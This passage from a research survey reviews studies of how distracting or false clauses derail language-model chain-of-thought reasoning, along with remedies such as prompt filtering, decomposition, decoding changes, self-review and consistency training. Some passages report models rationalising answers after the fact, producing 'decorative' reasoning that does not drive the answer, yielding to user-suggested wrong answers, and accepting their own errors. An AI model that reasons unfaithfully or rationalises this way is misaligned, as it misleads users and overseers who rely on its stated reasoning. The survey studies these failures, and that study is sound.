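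In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as one for a plan to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers to encourage a calculation. They report that brief extra instructions substantially reduced the failures. However, every request is impossible, so an instruction that just made a model object more often would also raise its score.

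Stating the obstacle doesn't always lead a model to refuse. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases, and correctly refused in 27.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem but went along in 13.5% of cases, and correctly refused in 54.8%. Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already failed on, so these rates overstate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

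### Telling a model to follow its steps

A prompt can also instruct the model to base its answer on the steps it has written. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, an August audit of 14 models on medical multiple-choice questions. They altered either the question or the written steps and recorded whether the answer changed.

In the main audit, which did not use the special instruction, Xu and colleagues found that the answers depended little on the chains. In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the chain nor changed the answer. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible,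 or at least not clearly wrong, in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. A chain can also take account of a change without mentioning it.

Two other tests support the same conclusion. Deleting, reordering or otherwise altering steps in the chain barely changed median accuracy. Among nine open models, answering with a chain was no more accurate than answering directly (median difference −0.4 percentage points). This is consistent with the small benefit Kurtulush found on general-knowledge questions.

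Xu and colleagues then added one of two instructions to the prompt. One required the answer to be "DERIVABLE from the reasoning steps you wrote". The other was to identify and ignore irrelevant information, such as anecdotes or family history. The table shows how often edits changed the answer. "Meaningful" edits altered clinical evidence or a reasoning step, while "harmless" edits included paraphrasing and adding irrelevant sentences.

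| Model and instruction | Meaningful edits | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, standard | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, derive from steps | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ignore distractors | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, derive from steps | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ignore distractors | 13.6% | 10.5% |

According to Xu and colleagues, telling the model to derive its answer from its steps made the chain more influential "in both directions". GPT-4o-mini became more responsive to meaningful edits, but also to edits that shouldn't have mattered. Their overall score gives equal weight to changing the answer after a meaningful edit and keeping it after a harmless one:

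0.5 × 0.044 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.025) = 0.510.

The score was also 0.510 without the instruction, so the two increases cancelled out.

The effect is small, at just over one percentage point in each direction, and Qwen2.5-14B didn't show it. The rates also combine edits to the chain with edits to the question, and a changed question can affect the answer without going through the chain. These rates are therefore only weak evidence that the instruction made either model rely more on its steps.

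The instruction is flawed because it allows rationalisation. It tells the model to "revise your reasoning until the letter you choose is a direct consequence" if the answer doesn't follow from the steps. A model can obey this by keeping its answer and rewriting the reasons.

Telling the two models, both from 2024, to ignore distractors made them change their answers more often after harmless and meaningful edits alike. Xu and colleagues don't explain why, but asking a model to sort facts into relevant and irrelevant may give it another decision to get wrong. The instruction also leaves the distracting text in place, unlike filtering the prompt before the reasoning starts. The published rates don't separate added distractors from other harmless edits, so the models may have become better at ignoring distractors but less stable in other ways.

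### Worked examples with bad steps

Developers can also impose a structure by showing the model solved examples, but the model may copy any faults in them. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), Zhou, Tao and colleagues gave models examples with correct questions and answers but bad steps in between. Some of these steps were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the Earth's five oceans in the middle of an addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. Others were wrong, such as a stray sum in ordinary base-10 arithmetic.

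GPT-3.5, now obsolete, solved 46.4% of the base-9 problems when given three clean examples. The next table shows the results when Zhou and colleagues added bad steps to the examples.

| Bad steps in each example | Irrelevant steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| 4 of 12 | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| 6 of 14 | 26.6% | 6.0% |

The model solved 7.2% with no examples, so the worst examples were slightly more harmful than none. Giving each example the correct steps from a different example lowered accuracy less, to 34.5%. The model seems to learn a way of working from the examples, and a wrong step disrupts this more than a mismatch between question and solution.

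Asking GPT-3.5 to correct itself lowered its average accuracy from 32.1% to 15.0% when the examples in the prompt contained irrelevant steps, and from 46.4% to 24.3% when the examples were clean. Zhou and colleagues had more success when they gave the model one clean example, asked it to rewrite the faulty ones to match, and took a vote over several attempts. When the examples contained wrong steps, this method raised average accuracy from 13.1% to 53.7%. Voting alone reached only 18.5%, so most of the improvement came from the clean example and the rewriting.

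The GSM-NoOp results for Llama-3-8B showed that good examples don't necessarily give comparable protection. The newer reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from a wrong step in their own chains, but a wrong step in a worked example is harder to recover from in one respect, because the prompt presents the example's steps as a pattern to follow.

### Sub-questions in one context or several

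*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest comparison of different prompt structures and one of the oldest. It tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, including whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned freely. With *decomposition*, it wrote and answered sub-questions about the dog's breed, the size of that breed and the size of a pouch. In the *factored* version, it answered each sub-question in a separate context that left out the original question, and then received all the answers together.

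Radhakrishnan and colleagues also ran one test in which the user suggested a wrong answer and another in which they corrupted one step of the reasoning. The table shows the results, with the relative drop calculated from the two accuracies.

| Form of the reasoning | Accuracy | With a wrong suggestion | Relative drop | Answers changed by a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | 63.1% | 20.8% | not applicable |
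| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 64.7% | 24.8% | 9.6% |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 56.5% | 34.0% | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 72.6% | 11.2% | 33.6% |

Within a single context, where the model could see the user's suggestion while it chose and answered the sub-questions, more structure made it more vulnerable to that suggestion. Factored decomposition reduced this influence, probably because a sub-question such as one about the size of a Great Dane doesn't include the suggestion. The benefit didn't extend to every kind of bias. The three written forms differed little when the correct option in all the examples was A.

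Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat the higher numbers in the last column as a sign of greater faithfulness, although a model that depends more on its steps is also more exposed to mistakes in them. Garcia's later results on copied answer lines make the column harder to interpret. In the printed examples, the ordinary chain ends with a stated answer, whereas the decompositions stop after the last sub-answer. A model writing an ordinary chain could therefore recover from a corrupted step and state the right answer before the final question. Some of the gap between 9.6% and 28.7% may come from this extra chance to correct the mistake.

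However, the separate contexts reduced accuracy when nobody suggested a wrong answer, with factored decomposition scoring 4.2 points below a chain of thought. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own and then repeated them without fixing the wording.

Separating the contexts also doesn't help if the sub-question is badly chosen. In the car wash example, "How long does it take to walk 100 metres?" can be answered correctly without revealing the mistake, but answering "What has to be at the car wash?" reveals it. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, "How many kiwis did he pick on Sunday?" leaves out the size of the fruit, but "How many normal-sized kiwis did he pick on Sunday?" carries the spurious clause into the new context.

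## What removes a false clause

The earliest remedy is to delete the false clause before the model starts reasoning. This targets the first premise, uptake, because a model can't take up a clause it never reads. If the deletion succeeds, the model has no false clause to defend. Other remedies act while the model writes its answer, after it has answered, or during training.

### Filtering the prompt

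In *System 2 Attention (IS SOMETHING YOU MIGHT NEED TOO)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had Llama-2-70B-chat, now obsolete, rewrite each prompt without its irrelevant parts and then answer using only the rewritten version. In one problem, Mary has three times as much candy as Megan, who has 5 pieces, and then adds 10 more. Max, who is also mentioned, has 1,000 more books than Mary. Given the full text, the model put the 1,000 books into an equation about candy and answered 328. Its rewritten version left Max out, and it then correctly answered 25. On GSM-IC problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

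The gain was larger on factual questions to which a user had added a tentative opinion. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the model's 82.0% when the user gave no opinion. But the filter removed correct opinions as well as incorrect ones, and when the user suggested the right answer, the model did better with the original prompt.

Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, added a check before anything is ignored. Their method, I³C, has three steps:

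1. A small language model turns the question and each condition of the problem into vectors. A condition becomes a suspect if its cosine similarity to the question, or its average similarity to the other conditions, is below 0.5.
2. A larger model reads the whole problem and judges whether each suspect is relevant.
3. The prompt gives these verdicts before the problem and tells the model to ignore the irrelevant conditions.

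Adding the verdicts to a prompt with worked examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 5.1 and 7.8 percentage points on two sets of GSM-IC problems.

An example from the I³C paper shows why the method's second step matters. Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is in inches. The similarity test flags Mary's height, but it also flags "He grows 6 inches". A filter that deleted both sentences would leave Steve at 66 inches instead of the correct 72. I³C can still keep the sentence about his growth in the second step. System 2 Attention can't recover a wrongly deleted sentence, because the model answers without seeing the original. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe a variant that keeps the original beside the rewritten version, but then the irrelevant text can distract the model again.

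The similarity test could also miss the clause about Oliver's kiwis. That clause describes the same fruit as the rest of the problem, so it may well score above 0.5, in which case the larger model would never check it.

A filter that removes irrelevant clauses can lower overall accuracy if it also deletes conditions needed to solve the problems. With a chain of thought, Llama-3.3-70B solved 95.0% of Qu and Gomes's clean problems and 78.0% of those with an irrelevant clause. If one problem in ten contains such a clause, overall accuracy is 93.3%. Removing every such clause would raise this to 95.0%. But if the filter also deletes a needed condition from a share d of all problems, and each deletion makes the answer wrong, accuracy is 95.0% × (1 − d). By this rough calculation, the filter improves accuracy only if d is below about 1.8%.

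### Filtering with newer models

Newer reasoning models seem to gain little from filtering. Lee and colleagues, who built the benchmark of random documents, chat histories and hard negatives, tried a prompt that guides the model to find and use the relevant material in a long context. The prompt changed the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, by −1.6% to +1.6%, depending on the distractor, and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B by −6.2% to +2.0%.

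Three methods that refine the prompt over several rounds or keep notes outside it brought no noticeable improvement in tests. They removed only part of the distracting text and sometimes discarded information needed for the task. The model that does the filtering reads the same distractors, so it can make the same mistake about what is relevant.

These methods are more elaborate than a single rewrite, and many of the distractors were whole documents or conversations. The results therefore don't show that System 2 Attention would fail on a short problem with one irrelevant clause. They are consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that an instruction to ignore distractors in medical questions made two models' answers less stable.

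### Making the answer follow the chain

A model may reject a clause in its chain and still give the answer that the clause suggested. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, tried to prevent this by changing how the software picks the tokens of the answer:

1. The model writes a chain of thought r for the question q, without a final answer.
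2. For each token y of the answer, the software runs the model on the question with the chain, and separately on the question alone.
3. It favours tokens that the chain has made more likely, using the formula below.

p̂(y) ∝ p(y | q, r) × [p(y | q, r) / p(y | q)]^α

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and α sets the strength of the correction. Yamaguchi used α = 1. Both runs also include any answer tokens already written.

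Suppose that a chain about Oliver's kiwis correctly reaches 190, but the model still favours 185 because of the clause. To use invented probabilities, the model gives 185 60% and 190 40% with the chain, but 90% and 10% from the question alone. The formula gives 185 a weight of 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 and 190 a weight of 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6, so the probability of 190 doubles from 40% to 80%.

The next table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B, with the same chains in both columns.

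| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | Yamaguchi's method |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 50.2% | 52.3% |

Most gains are small. The large one is on MATH, where 17.2% is surprisingly low for this model, so that gain may be partly due to answer formatting.

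This method strengthens the second premise, that the answer depends on the chain. Strengthening it helps only if the chain is right. When Yamaguchi replaced each chain with one from a different question, accuracy on GSM8K was 43.4% with ordinary decoding and 27.8% with the new method. An annotator also read the chains that Qwen3-8B had written for 1,319 GSM8K problems. The method corrected 10 of the 33 wrong answers that followed a correct chain under ordinary decoding, and none of the 110 that followed a faulty chain.

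The formula could also make such errors worse, as Yamaguchi warns. If the chain subtracts the five kiwis, the model might give the answer 185 a probability of 60% with the chain and 20% without it. The formula would then raise that answer's probability to 90%. Amplifying selected attention heads, as Qu and Gomes did, at least acts on the plan that the chain follows.

### Reviewing an error as one's own or someone else's

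The simplest remedy after the model has answered is to have it review its work. This counters entrenchment by giving the model another chance to drop the false clause, but the text it reviews still contains its defence of that clause. If a model tends not to reject its own words, it should correct the same error more often when the error seems to come from someone else.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing an identical error either in the model's unfinished reply or in the user's message. Some errors were trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Others were wrong steps planted in GSM8K solutions or real errors in solutions by language models. Tsui defined the *blind spot* as

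1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers from errors in its own reply as often as from errors in the user's message, and 1 means that it never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average was 0.645 across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs recovered from 91.6% of the GSM8K errors in its own reply and 88.9% of those in the user's message. Appending "Wait" to the error reduced the blind spot of the models without reasoning training by 89.3% on average.

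The wording of the error is the same in both conditions, but when the error is in the user's message, the model also gets a new turn. Jia and Mu avoided a separate turn in their planted-error experiment because it lets the model work out the answer again from the question. Part of the blind spot may therefore arise because the model solves the problem again in the new turn, not because it is more willing to criticise someone else's text.

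Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting natural errors as the user's evidently does not lead models to correct most of them, perhaps because the models lack the knowledge to recognise them.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested how well a model reviews its own work without the session history. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them in the original session or in a new one that contained only the finished text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 28.6% in a new session, 27.1% in the original session, and 21.7% for a second review in the original session.

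The new session was clearly better than the second review (p = 0.004) but not clearly better than the first (p = 0.26). Song excluded one run from the first-review average because its records could not be verified. Every kind of review missed most of the errors, and this small study gives little reason to expect a new session alone to help much.

### Starting again from the problem

A fresh instance can also solve the problem without seeing any earlier answer, which removes all the text that could entrench the clause. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such fresh attempts with attempts made after the model read a wrong solution, which the prompt told it to verify first. The table shows accuracy on 13 hard problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

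| Model | Problem only | With one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The differences for GPT-5 and Gemini are small for a set of 13 problems, and on some other problem sets those models lost no accuracy. The open models usually lost much more, and telling them that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. In a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, the solutions a model wrote after seeing a wrong one resembled it more closely than the solutions it wrote from scratch did.

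GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas a majority vote over separate attempts became more accurate. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting or filtering the wrong solution, and training models to start again once they had rejected it. Both helped, but neither fully restored the accuracy of a fresh attempt.

A fresh attempt still contains the original problem, so it doesn't prevent uptake. If Oliver's five kiwis lead a model to plan a subtraction before it writes anything, another instance will probably plan the same subtraction. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of repetition in questions about medical images. Six open models retried questions they had answered wrongly, without seeing their earlier answers, and 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

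Repetition on this scale doesn't require entrenchment. Let e be the probability that a model makes a particular error in one attempt at a given problem. Among the problems where the first attempt made that error, the probability that an independent second attempt repeats it is

E[e²] / E[e],

where E is the average over all problems. Suppose that e is 0.05 for four-fifths of the problems and 0.9 for the rest. The model then makes the error in 22% of first attempts, but a fresh instance repeats it in about 75% of those cases.

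Fresh attempts may have done better in Cheng and colleagues' experiment because the team chose problems that leading open models solved only some of the time, so a new attempt had a reasonable chance of succeeding. Jin and colleagues started from each model's own wrong answers, many of which were to questions the model would almost always get wrong.

Jin and colleagues also had models judge proposed answers in a new context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. They accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, although nothing in the prompt identified the source. After adjustment for each model's leniency and how convincing its errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. The judge saw only the question, the image and the answer, so an earlier chain of thought can't explain this preference, but the model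 could have made the same misreading both times.

MirageCheck tests one specific difference between two answers. The model first answers the question again and identifies what would decide between the old answer and the new one. A fresh instance then checks that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and another instance decides which answer the observation supports. This lowered the rate of accepted errors by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer.

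For the kiwi problem, the equivalent check would be to ask a fresh instance whether a smaller-than-average kiwi still counts as one kiwi. This counters elaboration by testing the clause instead of arguing for it further. A preliminary version of the check rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also raised false alarms, rejecting 12.1% of the right ones.

### Training on chains written without the bias

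Training can attack uptake without anyone having to identify the clause in each new prompt. Chua and colleagues did this with *bias-augmented consistency training*. Let x be a question, c a chain that the model has written for it, and x′ the same question with a user's suggested answer. The training minimises

−log P(c | x′),

so the model learns to write the same chain whether or not the suggestion is there. The chain doesn't need to be correct, so the method requires no answer key. The suggested answer was random and therefore sometimes right, which kept the model from learning just to avoid whatever the user proposed.

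Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on questions where suggestions were the only influence, then tested it on eight other influences. A control model received the same amount of training on questions without suggestions. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose an answer when the prompt favoured it. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

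| Influence | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Written argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of all eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

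The training reduced the effect of suggestions by 86% and the average effect of the other influences by 37%. It worked well against an irrelevant fact, the other influence most like the kiwi clause. It was much less effective against an answer already in the model's reply or a written argument, which are closer to the conditions for elaboration and entrenchment. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, so learning to disregard a suggested answer doesn't help much.

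The method also needs a version of each prompt without the bias. That version is easy to produce when the trainer adds the clause, but not when an irrelevant clause is already part of a user's question. The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes. A model that learns to disregard additions to a prompt may disregard some that matter. These results are for GPT-3.5 only, so they may not carry over to current reasoning models.

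### Rewarding the right evidence

Lee and colleagues trained newer models by reinforcement learning on questions mixed with distractors. Rewarding only the final answer also rewards a model that used a distractor and was right by luck, so they added a second reward, RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward). The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning chain. Another model compares that passage with a reference, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

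The table shows average scores with hard negatives, the distractors that resemble the question.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE added about 2 points for each model. In the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the ordinary reward. The DeepSeek model's jump looks so large partly because these are harmonic means and its score on one customer-service task rose from 0.8% to 6.3%. Training the models instead to imitate written solutions to the same kind of questions lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 27.5.

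The share of chains that went wrong because of a distractor fell during training with RARE, which suggests that RARE makes models less likely to use distractors. But RARE requires a reference for what is useful, and it doesn't reward a model for dropping a clause it has already used. In the kiwi problem, a model could copy the three daily counts into the marked passage, earn the reward, and still subtract five.

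To improve that later correction, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 chains that contained errors and corrections, and the model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the chains were not about mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correction. It still recovered from only 36.3% of the GSM8K errors planted in its own replies.
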